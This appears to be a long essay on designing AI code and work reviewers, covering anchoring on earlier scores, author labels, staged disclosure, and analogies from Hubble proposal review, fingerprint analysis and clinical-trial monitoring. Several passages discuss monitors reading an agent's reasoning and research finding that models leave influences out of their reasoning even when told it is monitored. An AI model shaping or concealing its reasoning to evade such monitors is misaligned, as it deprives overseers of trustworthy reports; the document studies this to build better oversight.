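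The second question works better partly because it asks directly about what the researchers were measuring. A general quality rating did about as well for the two stronger judges (slightly worse for GPT-6 Luna and slightly better for Gemma 4) and clearly better for Qwen. Still, a developer who wants to know whether a code change prevents a crash should ask the reviewer what happens when the basket is empty, not whether the author's explanation is correct.

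A separate model or program should extract the claims from the full text, because the proposer may leave out its weakest ones. The developer can then put each claim to the reviewer as an open question, such as "What else calls this function?", and require the reviewer to report the evidence it finds or mark the claim as unverified. The developer can also withhold the claims until the reviewer has recorded a verdict on the change alone.

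An agent that writes code and runs commands may need two reviewers. One judges the finished code, using the requirements and a list of claims. The other reads the agent's full reasoning alongside its actions and looks for misconduct. If the developer uses verdicts to train the agent, it should leave out the second reviewer's, because the agent may otherwise learn to write reasoning that this reviewer approves of. According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on a model's chain of thought for this reason.

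## Showing the reviewer earlier scores and reviews

In their reasoning, proposers usually argue for their own answers. An earlier review comes from someone with less at stake, and a later reviewer has good reasons to want to see it.

The best reason to show a reviewer earlier reviews is to check whether the proposer made the requested changes. Suppose a reviewer asks for a test of what happens when the network fails, and the proposer sends back a new version without one. A new reviewer who hasn't seen the request may not think of that test. *LLM-REVal* (2025) compared reviews of 22 AI-written papers with reviews of their revised versions. The later reviews no longer raised 117 of the original complaints, but when two of the researchers checked those complaints against the text, they agreed that the revision had improved matters in only 81 cases. So if a later reviewer doesn't repeat a complaint,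 that is weak evidence that the proposer fixed the problem.

Showing reviewers the earlier reviews can also save work. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes how machine-learning conferences short of qualified reviewers have tried this. In 2020, NeurIPS required anyone resubmitting a rejected paper to declare what they had changed, and IJCAI made authors put the full old reviews in front of the paper. Authors seem less keen on the idea. ICFP, a conference on functional programming, dropped its option to upload old reviews because nobody had used it.

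Finally, seeing an earlier score can make a noisy reviewer's score more accurate. If two reviewers' scores are each typically off by one point and their errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by about 0.7 points. A reviewer who moves toward the earlier score gets some of this benefit. But software can average two scores just as well when neither reviewer has seen the other's.

### What a copied opinion is worth

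Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer misses 20% of the faults that got past the first, so only 4% get past both. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the second review catches nothing new, and 20% get past both.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share m of the faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that escapes both is

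m² + r × m(1 − m).

The 4% is a best case even for AI reviewers that never see each other's verdicts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families separately judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With that correlation, the two reviewers in the example would both miss about 10% of faults. Kohli calculates that the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. Showing one judge another's verdict would probably make their errors even more alike.

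Two independent reviewers raise more false alarms than a pair in which the second copies the first. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound work, and one objection is enough to reject it, the independent pair rejects 19% of sound work and the copying pair rejects 10%.

In many countries, two people read each breast screening mammogram. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, cite a Dutch study in which screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision, and 76% when they could. But blinding also led to more biopsies of women who turned out not to have cancer.

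Cooper and colleagues analyzed the screening of 1.1 million women in England, where a third reader or a group settles disagreements. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for more tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded to that decision and 33.0% if not. When the first reader saw no problem, knowing this made almost no difference to the second. Second readers therefore seem to have agreed to call back some women whose recall they would otherwise have questioned, and those cases could skip the third opinion. The study found no clear difference in how many cancers the screening detected. It was observational, and first readers at the blinded centres also called back fewer women, so the centres may have differed in other ways.

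Some deference to an earlier reviewer may be sensible. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The study found no harm to patients' outcomes, and suggests that newly qualified readers could learn from seeing a colleague's decision. But a second reader who defers to the first does not give the service a fully independent second opinion.

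### A low score on an unchanged text

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score anchors an AI judge's verdict. The researchers used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt gave one of three accounts of the text's history:

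- nothing at all
- a statement that the text was a revision
- the same statement with an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to just under 4

The texts themselves never changed. The table compares the prompt that included an earlier score with the one that gave no history.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
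|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though for two of them the drop was very small. Among the score changes, only Llama 3.1 8B's could easily be due to the choice of texts. The two rises in the share passed could also easily be due to that choice. Scores fell least on code review, by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 on the other kinds of task. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may react differently.

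The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. GPT-4.1 was 93% likely to give one story a 5 when the prompt gave no history. When the prompt included an earlier score, it almost always gave the story a 4, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. It may have been reacting to being told that the story had failed before. With one of the summaries, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. Because every prompt with an earlier score also gave the attempt count, the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

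The earlier scores were deliberately uninformative, but the prompt presented them as real. If a competent reviewer had really given the text a 2, that would be some evidence of a fault, and a judge could reasonably lower its own score in response. Like the experiments with author labels, this one therefore measures the harm of showing such information but not the benefit.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used real data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted 441 messages into three classes, and an older model had put 222 of them in the wrong class. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these 222 when it couldn't see the older model's label and 25 when it could, a drop of 48%. The researchers then attached wrong labels to the 219 messages the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly with no label, and it switched to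 the wrong label on 17 of those 167, or about 10%.

Even this test leaves out the possible benefit of showing labels, because GPT-4.1 never saw the older model's correct ones. On the 219 messages the older model labeled correctly, GPT-4.1 made 52 mistakes by itself, and seeing the correct labels might have prevented some of them. Showing the older model's real labels on all 441 messages would have led GPT-4.1 to make 23 fewer corrections. Preventing 23 of its own mistakes without causing new ones would have offset that loss. The study doesn't show whether the labels would help or hurt overall, so a developer would need to test GPT-4.1 with the correct labels shown too.

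Prompting did not reliably solve the problem. On one summary, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's mark by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.63 with one asking for step-by-step analysis, and by 0.46 with one warning the model to disregard earlier scores. The warning worked better on the messaging data, where wrong labels no longer lowered accuracy on the 219 messages, though GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label on 7 that it had judged correctly without one. Wrong labels on the other 222 still reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%.

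A developer can't add a fixed correction to the scores either, because judges react differently to other opinions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without seeing six other participants' views on the question. Those views shifted different judges' ratings in opposite directions.

### Telling people that a paper was rejected

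Stelmakh and colleagues ran a similar test on people. They recruited mostly master's and PhD students from leading American universities who hoped to review for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Each student reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers, which yielded 133 usable reviews. Every paper had a short checklist from its authors on the first page. For a randomly chosen half of the students, the checklist included a note that NeurIPS had rejected the paper the year before.

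Students who saw that line scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Of the narrower ratings, quality fell the most, by 0.46 points out of 5, while the fall in originality could have been due to chance. The students were about equally confident in their reviews whether or not they saw the line.

A shift of this size can decide whether a selective conference accepts a paper. Stelmakh and colleagues cite figures from ICML 2012, where papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as those with 2.33. A single reviewer lowering their score by one point accounts for the gap between those averages.

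The effect might have some benefits, since authors who know that a rejection will count against them may improve a paper before resubmitting it, which would save reviewers' time. But the NeurIPS experiment with two parallel committees showed that committees often disagree about the same paper, so a sound paper can be rejected by bad luck and then penalized for it at its next review. Stelmakh and colleagues add that unconventional work is already harder to get accepted and may need no major changes.

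The students learned only that the paper had been rejected. They didn't see the old reviews or what the authors had changed, either of which might have weakened or strengthened the effect. More experienced reviewers might also be less affected.

### Findings that a reviewer can check

Unlike a bare score or rejection, a specific finding such as "line 40 never checks the length of the input" gives a reviewer something to look up in the work. Programmers often get such findings from static analysers, which inspect code without running it, and now pass them to AI reviewers.

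Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how AI models use an analyser's notes when they look for security flaws. The models examined C and C++ functions, some with a known vulnerability and some with the vulnerability repaired. They saw no notes, true notes, or false notes. The false notes reported either that the code contained a safety check when it did not (a false assurance) or that a check was missing when it was there (a false alarm).

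True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points in the two model configurations tested. False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek's deepseek-chat caught to 64%, from 75% with true notes about the same operations. Four of seven models added later lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. With deepseek-chat, they raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%.

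The models' answers suggest why. A model usually looked for a check and found it when told that it was missing, but often repeated the claim and moved on when told that it was present. Deepseek-chat disputed notes containing false alarms in 80% of its answers, but notes containing false assurances in only 28%. When instructed in a separate prompt to check every claim, however, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually tell that an assurance was wrong, but it often didn't check during the review.

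Not every model behaved this way. Qwen-plus disagreed with false assurances more often than with false alarms. False assurances barely reduced its accuracy on the first set of functions but lowered it by 11 points on a later set. Kimi K2.6 called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

Human readers of medical scans seem more easily swayed by alarms. The English second readers followed their colleagues' alarms but not their all-clears. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans as normal without AI, but only 23% of the same scans when AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings. The difference from code may arise because a single line can disprove a false alarm about code, while a faint shape on a scan may stay ambiguous however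 long someone looks at it.

Removing all the assurances can make reviews worse, because many are true. When Liu and Gao removed them from accurate notes, deepseek-chat caught 10 percentage points fewer of the vulnerable functions. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify at first raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points, but on new functions the gain was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Checking each claim against the code in a separate call to the model, then showing the reviewer which claims the code contradicted, worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

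If AI reviewers treat an earlier review the way they treat an analyser's notes, it is safer to show them the review's complaints than its reassurances. A reviewer can check a complaint such as "the total is wrong when the basket is empty", but may skip the payment code after reading "I checked the payment code and it is fine".

### Passing on the requests without the verdict

A developer with only one reviewer for a revised draft can show that reviewer the list of requested changes without the old score and decision. Each request should name something to check in the new version, such as "Add a test for an empty basket." A comment like "the testing is careless" mainly passes on the earlier reviewer's low opinion. A long list will still suggest that the first draft was poor. Neither Kapetanovic and colleagues nor Liu and Gao tested a list like this, so the case for it rests on separate evidence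 about how judges treated scores and how they treated specific findings.

With two reviewers, the developer can have one check the fixes and the other judge the quality of the work afresh. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for computational linguistics conferences, does something similar. Authors who resubmit a paper can ask for the same reviewers or different ones. Returning reviewers see the authors' notes on their changes and judge whether they dealt with the earlier criticisms. These reviewers should not raise new issues unless the revision created them. New reviewers must form their own opinion before they can see the old reviews.

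People don't always keep to these roles. *Resubmission does not work as intended in ARR* (2025) reports that all the returning reviewers of one paper raised new issues, and one of them submitted almost the same review as before. A developer can hold an AI reviewer to the role more firmly by accepting only "done", "not done" or "cannot tell" for each request.

The AI model that checks the fixes needs the requests, the old version and the new version, but not its old session. Song's results on repeated review in one session are a reason to start a new one. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) used a similar arrangement, giving models a review comment, the code it referred to and the later changes, and asking whether the programmer had addressed the comment. The quality reviewer should preferably come from a different model family, though Kohli's results suggest that it will still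 share some of the first reviewer's mistakes.

| Part of the earlier review | Reviewer who checks the fixes | Reviewer who judges quality |
|---|---|---|
| Score, or decision to accept or reject | Hide | Hide |
| Requested changes | Show | Hide |
| Statements that part of the work is sound | Hide, or check separately first | Hide |
| The proposer's notes on what changed | Show, as claims to test | Hide |

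If every round uses a new quality reviewer, each one can find new faults and the work may never pass. ACL Rolling Review tells substitute reviewers to present new complaints as suggestions unless they concern critical soundness problems. A developer could adopt the same rule and let only serious new faults block a revised draft.

The quality reviewer may also object to something the first reviewer asked for, such as a longer explanation. Neither reviewer can see this conflict, so someone with access to both reviews has to decide which request to follow before the proposer revises again.

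## Judging blind first and revealing more afterwards

ACL Rolling Review lets new reviewers read a paper's old reviews once they have formed their own opinion, and Google's extension let code reviewers uncover an author's name with a button. Both withhold information at first and make it available later. This order makes sense because a reviewer can't unlearn a name. In staged disclosure, the reviewer also records a verdict before learning more, so anyone can see what the new information changed.

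### How astronomers share out Hubble time

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore decides who may use the Hubble Space Telescope. Since 2018 it has hidden the applicants from its reviewers until they have finished ranking the proposals. For the 2026 round, more than 200 reviewers had about 880 proposals to judge, according to Peeples (2026), in *HST Cycle 34 Discussion Panelist Orientation*. Most proposals go through these steps:

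1. The applicants write a proposal that doesn't identify them. They cite their own papers in the third person. If they have unpublished data or private software, they cite it as a "private communication", which tells reviewers that it is available but not whose it is.
2. They also write a short statement headed "Team Expertise and Background", with names, which STScI holds back.
3. Four or five reviewers separately grade the proposal on its importance to its own subfield, its importance to the rest of astronomy, and whether it needs Hubble. STScI drops the proposals with the worst grades. It doesn't show the panel the grades of the others, so that they can't anchor the discussion.
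4. The panel discusses the remaining proposals, grades them again and agrees on a ranking. An STScI scientist attends and can stop any talk about who the applicants are.
5. STScI freezes the ranking. It then shows the panel the names and team statements, but only for the proposals that rank high enough to receive time.
6. The panel may flag a team that clearly can't do the work it proposes. It must give detailed reasons, and STScI's director makes the decision.

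The panel can't move a proposal up at this point. Jones (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, reminds reviewers that if the director rejects a flagged project, the next one on the list doesn't replace it, and the panel can't give the observing time to anyone else. A panelist therefore can't help a friend just below the cutoff by attacking a team above it.

Jones tells panels to flag a team only in extreme cases, or "10-sigma outliers", perhaps when a team lacks the expertise for an exceptionally difficult analysis. Inexperience with Hubble data is not a reason to flag a team, and neither is a failure to publish results from earlier observations.

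STScI has tightened this last step since it wrote the original rules, *HST Cycle 26 Anonymous Proposal Reviews*. In 2018 panels could skip the team statements, and most did. Panels must now read them, which takes about 20 minutes. Both the original rules and the more recent *HST Anonymous Proposal Reviews* let a majority of the panel flag a team, while Jones and the current *Dual Anonymous Proposals Guide for Reviewers* call for consensus.

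STScI tried milder measures first. Over four rounds, it took the lead applicant's name off the front page, replaced first names with initials and finally listed the whole team alphabetically. Sembach (2021), the institute's director at the time, said in the talk *STScI Dual-Anonymous Peer Reviews* that none of these changes had a significant effect on the gap between men's and women's success. Two outside consultants, Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk, then sat in on the panels. They found no gender gap in the grades that reviewers gave on their own, but the usual gap appeared in the final results. About 60% of the discussions had touched on the team's qualifications, past work or citations, which panelists could still recall because the names were only partly hidden.

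Full blinding changed these conversations. *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* (Strolger and Natarajan, 2019) describes a reviewer who wondered aloud who a team was, to work out what other data and telescopes it could use. The panel realized that the proposal should have stated what supporting data the project would have. Like many of the Google engineers who pressed the button, this reviewer needed a particular fact rather than anyone's identity.

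### Success rates before and after

Parmar, Schartel and Santos-Lleó (2024), in *ESA Science Programme Missions*, give success rates for the four rounds before full blinding and the first four after. Sembach's talk includes counts of first-time principal investigators (proposal leaders) for seven rounds before and three after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of men's proposals | 25.1% | 16.2% |
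| Success rate of women's proposals | 22.2% | 14.8% |
| First-time investigators' share of accepted proposals | 6% | 29% |

The gender gap in success rates fell from 2.9 percentage points to 1.4. But success rates fell for everyone, so men's relative advantage shrank less, from about 13% to 9%. Sembach reports a larger improvement, from 5 points to 1, because his "before" period goes back to 2001 and his "after" period is one round shorter.

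The first blind round attracted attention because women did slightly better than men, with success rates of 8.7% and 8.0%. But only 40 proposals succeeded, and if one fewer had come from a woman, the rates would have been equal. The round was also unusual. Reid explains in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* that it ran four months late, left out small observing proposals, and drew requests for about 12 times the available time. Men did better again in the next three rounds.

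The change for newcomers is much larger. STScI accepted 112 proposals from first-time investigators in the seven rounds before blinding, and another 112 in just three rounds after it. These figures don't show how many newcomers applied, though. *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz, 2021) reports that STScI's consultations suggested junior scientists would be keener to lead proposals under blind review. If more newcomers applied, their share of accepted proposals could have grown even if reviewers had always treated them fairly.

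A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of blinding from the effects of other changes. STScI began policing the discussions in the same round, and applicants had to rewrite their proposals. Chance can also affect the comparison. *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid, 2014), which first documented the gap, found that it was small enough in any one round to be luck, and convincing only because it recurred in all eleven. The most detailed analysis, *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020), covers 15,545 applications. It found that women did significantly better in the last five rounds, but only one of those was fully blind.

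Evidence from other facilities is mixed. Men's proposals to use XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope, were 5% to 15% more successful than women's over two decades. That gap is close to Hubble's after blinding, although XMM-Newton had not adopted blind review. ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, began hiding names in 2021. First-time investigators still ranked lowest, differences between world regions persisted, and the rankings by gender didn't change significantly, according to *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (2022). *Anonymisation for equity and diversity in Australian research*, an announcement by the Australian government's Women in STEM Ambassador, reports that blinding helped early-career applicants, whatever their gender, in a trial at several Australian research facilities.

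These figures concern who received telescope time, not what they discovered with it. Uchida's conference experiment is better evidence on whether blinding costs quality.

### A last step that has never changed a result

STScI added the team-expertise stage because astronomers feared that an unqualified or dishonest team could write a convincing proposal. Jones reports that the institute has not removed a single proposal at this stage in eight years. Peeples tells panelists that the stage is there to "alleviate community anxieties" about blind review, even when they raise no concerns.

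The absence of rejections doesn't prove that a team's record is worthless as evidence. Panels have strict instructions about what counts as grounds for rejection, and a panel that rejects a team loses the observing time. After the first blind round, the physicist Chad Orzel suspected in *Thoughts on Gender-Blind Reviews in Astronomy* that the rule against replacing rejected proposals would keep rejections low, "possibly even zero". Having to reveal their names may also deter dishonest applicants, who would then never appear in the count.

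Hubble also has other safeguards. STScI explained in its 2018 answers to common questions that its staff help every successful team prepare its observations, assign a specialist to newcomers and don't carry out a program that proves infeasible. A separate committee reviews budgets with the names visible. These safeguards make a team's experience matter less than it would elsewhere. In Orzel's own field, atomic physics, researchers build their own apparatus, and a group that has already made an exotic state of matter is much more likely than other groups to make it again. Revealing the team in a last step might change more results there.

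### Recording the fingerprint before seeing the suspect's

Hubble's panels reveal the names after the judgment is complete. Forensic examiners can't wait until then to see the second fingerprint, because they have to look at both to decide whether the two match.

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners, after seeing Mayfield's clear print, had read some of its features into the blurred one from Madrid.

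To prevent this, Itiel Dror, William Thompson and colleagues (2015) proposed linear sequential unmasking in *Context Management Toolbox*, building on an earlier procedure for DNA. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner may revise the analysis of the trace afterwards, but only within limits, and must document each change.

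*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded* (Dror and Jeff Kukucka, 2021) extends the idea to decisions that involve no comparison, such as how to read a crime scene. The expert first examines the evidence itself and records an impression. Whoever controls the remaining information then orders it by its relevance, its objectivity and how strongly it could bias the expert. For example, an investigator would look at the room before hearing that the police suspect suicide.

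There is good evidence for the problem these procedures address. In 2006, Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. Five people is a tiny sample, but a larger study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2015), *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between analysis and comparison*, directly recorded how 170 examiners changed the features they had marked on a crime-scene print after seeing the comparison print. When they declared a match, they had added or deleted features in 90% of cases.

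Only one of those matches was wrong, so revising the first analysis is usually harmless and may help. But in the false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print. Nobody could have noticed this without a saved copy of the first analysis. Neither study measured how many errors the full procedure prevents, and there is much less evidence on that.

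Practitioners have raised several objections. One is that they need context to do the work at all. For example, a fingerprint examiner should know whether a print came from a curved bottle, because the curve distorts it. The expanded version allows this, since the fact is relevant, objective and unlikely to suggest a culprit. Another objection is that a clear print can reveal a real feature the examiner overlooked in a smudged one, which is a reason to permit documented changes. The procedure also needs someone to hold back the case file, and a small laboratory may have nobody to spare. Many examiners also don't think they need the procedure. When Kukucka and colleagues surveyed 403 examiners in 21 countries in 2017, fewer than half supported blind testing.

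### A committee that sees what the doctors can't

Clinical trials separate blind and informed judgment by giving them to different people. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors treating them know who is receiving the new drug, since a doctor who knew might look harder for signs of improvement. Someone still has to check whether the drug is killing people, so a data monitoring committee independent of the doctors reviews the results for each treatment group during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The committee keeps these interim results from the doctors.

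Some trials also blind the committee, by labelling the groups A and B. Curtis Meinert (1998), a clinical trials specialist, attacked this practice in *Masked Monitoring in Clinical Trials: Blind Stupidity?*, arguing that the committee's duty is to protect patients and that it can't weigh harm against benefit without knowing which group is which.

Suppose 10 patients have died in group A and 20 in group B. If group B is taking a placebo, the drug may be saving lives, and the committee might continue the trial until the evidence is strong enough to persuade other doctors. If group B is taking the drug, the committee should be ready to stop much sooner, because it takes less evidence to justify withdrawing a new drug that seems to be killing patients. A committee that sees only the labels A and B can't tell which situation it is in, so it can't set the right threshold for stopping.

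Defenders of masking reply that coded labels keep the committee more objective and limit the damage if interim results leak. A committee can ask for the code when a difference worries it. The US Food and Drug Administration sided mostly with Meinert in its 2006 guidance on these committees. It recommended that they generally have access to the actual treatment assignments, and warned that coded labels could make it harder to weigh risks against benefits. The agency published a draft revision in 2024.

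The two reviewers suggested earlier for coding agents divide the work the same way, with one reviewing the code and the other the reasoning. As in a trial, this works only if the blind reviewer doesn't learn what the informed one knows. Developers can enforce this more easily than a hospital can, because they control what each reviewer receives.

### A protocol for an AI reviewer

These practices can be combined into a procedure for reviewing an AI model's work.

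1. Give the reviewer the work and the governing material, including the user's decisions. Leave out the proposer's identity, its reasoning and any earlier verdicts.
2. Ask for a list of findings, with evidence for each, and then a verdict and a level of confidence. Have software save this answer where no later step can overwrite it.
3. Reveal one more item, and only if it could settle something that the first review left open. Begin with whatever is most relevant and objective and least likely to bias the reviewer. A test log should come before the proposer's explanation, and the explanation before the proposer's name.
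4. Ask for a second verdict. For each finding that changes, the reviewer must name the new item that prompted the change and point to evidence that confirms it.
5. Keep the first verdict unless the cited evidence holds up. A person, or a separate call to a model, can check it.
6. Use the proposer's identity only for narrow questions, such as whether it has permission to act. The answer may block the work, but a good reputation can't rescue work that the reviewer has rejected.

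For example, an agent plans to delete a folder of old backups to free disk space, and the company's rule is to keep a copy of every backup for 90 days.

| Stage | What the reviewer or software receives | Verdict | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The command, the list of files and the 90-day rule | Reject | One backup is only 40 days old |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning, which mentions a second copy on another server | Accept | The other server's file list shows an identical copy |
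| 3 | The agent's permissions | Block | The agent may not delete files on this server |

At stage 2, the reviewer has to look at the other server to confirm that the copy exists. The agent's statement that it exists would not justify the change, and neither would a remark like "The agent seems to have considered this carefully." Stage 3 doesn't need a language model, because ordinary software can look up the permission.

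Hubble's rule against promotion would be too strict for stage 2, where the reasoning led the reviewer to evidence that showed the deletion was safe. But explanations tend to make judges more lenient, so a developer should check a change from "reject" to "accept" with particular care when the only new material is the proposer's argument.

### Running the reviewer as two copies

Once a reviewer has given a blind verdict, nobody can find out what they would have thought had they seen the author's name from the start, because they have already committed to an opinion. An organizer can show the name to a second reviewer from the start, but reviewers also differ from one another. Uchida needed 245 reviewers to separate the effect of the names from those differences.

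A developer can start the same model twice, giving one copy only the work and the governing material, and the other copy the reasoning as well. Both have the same training and instructions, and neither is shown the other's verdict. If they disagree, the cause is either the added material or random variation between runs, and running each copy several times shows which is more likely. The developer can also return to the blind copy's saved session a week later with a new question, and that copy will still have no information about the author.

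Separate copies also avoid the weaker second look that Song found in same-session reviews, and the risk that the model anchors on its own first score. But the informed copy can't explain why its verdict differs from one it hasn't seen. A third session can do that part of step 4. It receives both lists of findings, but not the scores or what each copy was shown, and checks each disagreement against the work.

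Two copies that agree aren't two independent opinions, because they probably share even more mistakes than the different models Kohli tested. The comparison shows how much the extra material changed the verdict, but not which verdict is right. It also takes at least three calls instead of one, so a developer might reserve it for high-stakes decisions or run it on a sample of the work.

### Which parts have been tried on AI

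Researchers have tested several parts of this protocol on AI reviewers separately. None of the AI experiments described so far tested the whole sequence.

| Part of the protocol | Evidence from AI models | Model in human practice |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the governing material | Tested: judges found far more of the errors that depend on it | |
| Hiding the reasoning at first | Tested: on questions of fact and pictures, seeing it made most judges more lenient | Sequential unmasking |
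| Hiding names and earlier scores | Tested: both can shift verdicts on identical work | Hubble review |
| Using a new session for the second verdict | Partly tested, with planted errors | |
| Saving the first verdict and documenting changes | Not tested | Sequential unmasking |
| Letting identity block work but never rescue it | Not tested | Hubble review |
| Having a separate reviewer read the agent's reasoning | Monitors do better with the reasoning; the division of roles is not tested | Monitoring committees |
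| Comparing a blind copy with an informed one | Used in experiments to measure bias, but not tested as a way to reach better verdicts | None |

The documented reason for a change may be the hardest part to carry over to AI review. An examiner who has to write down why a fingerprint looks different on second viewing may be less likely to make careless changes, because writing the reason takes effort and could lead to cross-examination. A language model can easily produce a fluent reason for any change, including a reason that had nothing to do with its verdict. The written reason is therefore useful mainly for pointing to evidence. If the reviewer accepts the deletion because a second copy exists on the other server, the developer's software should open that server's file list and look for the copy.

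## Testing whether the chosen inputs help

An AI reviewer's explanations are poor evidence of whether an author's name or an old score swayed it. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. Each text had a label attributing it to a human expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time after the swap. Both models preferred texts labeled "human" to those labeled "language model", and "language model" to "unknown". None of their explanations mentioned a label, and they instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

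*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges, all now old. Their explanations mentioned the source label at most 2% of the time, even when swapping "human" and "language model" shifted Gemma 3's choices between short stories by 45 percentage points. The evidence that judges rarely mention the label is stronger than the evidence for the exact ranking of labels. The paper reports the "expert" label only for GPT-4o, and only against "unknown", so it has no direct comparison with "human". Each comparison used 100 pairs of texts, and some neighbouring labels in the ranking differ by only 4 points.

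Explanations can also make a model look more biased than it is. Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' stated ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, but swapping those labels barely changed its choices. A developer who searched the explanations for mentions of a label would have missed a strong bias in another model and suspected Qwen3-235B of one it hardly had.

Newer models that reason before answering still leave some of what influences them out of their written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models hints about a user's opinions. When the models decided to suit the user, they were less likely to say so in their reasoning if the hint came from a tool, such as an email search, than if it came in the user's message. Telling the models that someone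 would monitor their reasoning did not reliably remove this difference. The models were answering questions rather than reviewing work, but an AI reviewer that opens files also gets much of its information through tools.

### Swap the label and keep the work fixed

The first test is to change the stated fact and see whether the verdict changes. The developer gives the reviewer the same work in separate sessions, once with each label and once with no label. The results should include the shift for each document as well as the average shift, because most of the effect in Popov's study did not show up in the average.

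Pass-or-fail verdicts need the same care, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If swapping two labels moves ten verdicts toward the expert and ten away, 20 verdicts have changed but the net change is zero. Marioriyad and colleagues report net changes, so their percentages may understate how many choices the labels affected. The developer should also repeat the review with the same label to find out how often verdicts change by chance.

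The number of repetitions depends on how much scores vary and how small a shift matters. Popov calculated it for six labels and four documents, using

n = k σ² (z₁ + z₂)² / Δ².

Here n is the number of reviews needed for each label, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and Δ is the smallest shift worth detecting. The value of z₁ is 1.960 for a 5% risk of a false positive, and z₂ is 1.282 for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real shift of size Δ. The factor k depends on the comparison. Popov wanted to compare the average score under three AI names with the average under two other labels, which gives k = 3 × (1/3)² + 2 × (1/2)² = 5/6. A pilot run had a standard deviation of 0.536, so detecting a shift of 0.1 points requires

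n = 5/6 × 0.536² × (1.960 + 1.282)² / 0.1² ≈ 252.

Spread over four documents, that is 63 repetitions for each combination of document and label, or 1,512 reviews per judge. Comparing two single labels, such as "Chen" and "Sergey", makes k equal to 2 and requires about 151 repetitions per combination, which is why Popov ran 152.

These numbers are enough to detect an average shift across the four documents. Detecting a shift of 0.1 in one particular document takes four times as many repetitions. A developer who cares only about larger shifts in single documents needs fewer, because doubling the shift cuts the required number to a quarter. Detecting a half-point difference between two labels on one document takes about 25 repetitions. After that, adding documents usually helps more than adding repetitions. Popov's second study used 90 texts with 12 repetitions each. With so many documents,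 a few will appear to shift by chance, so the developer should retest those before acting on them.

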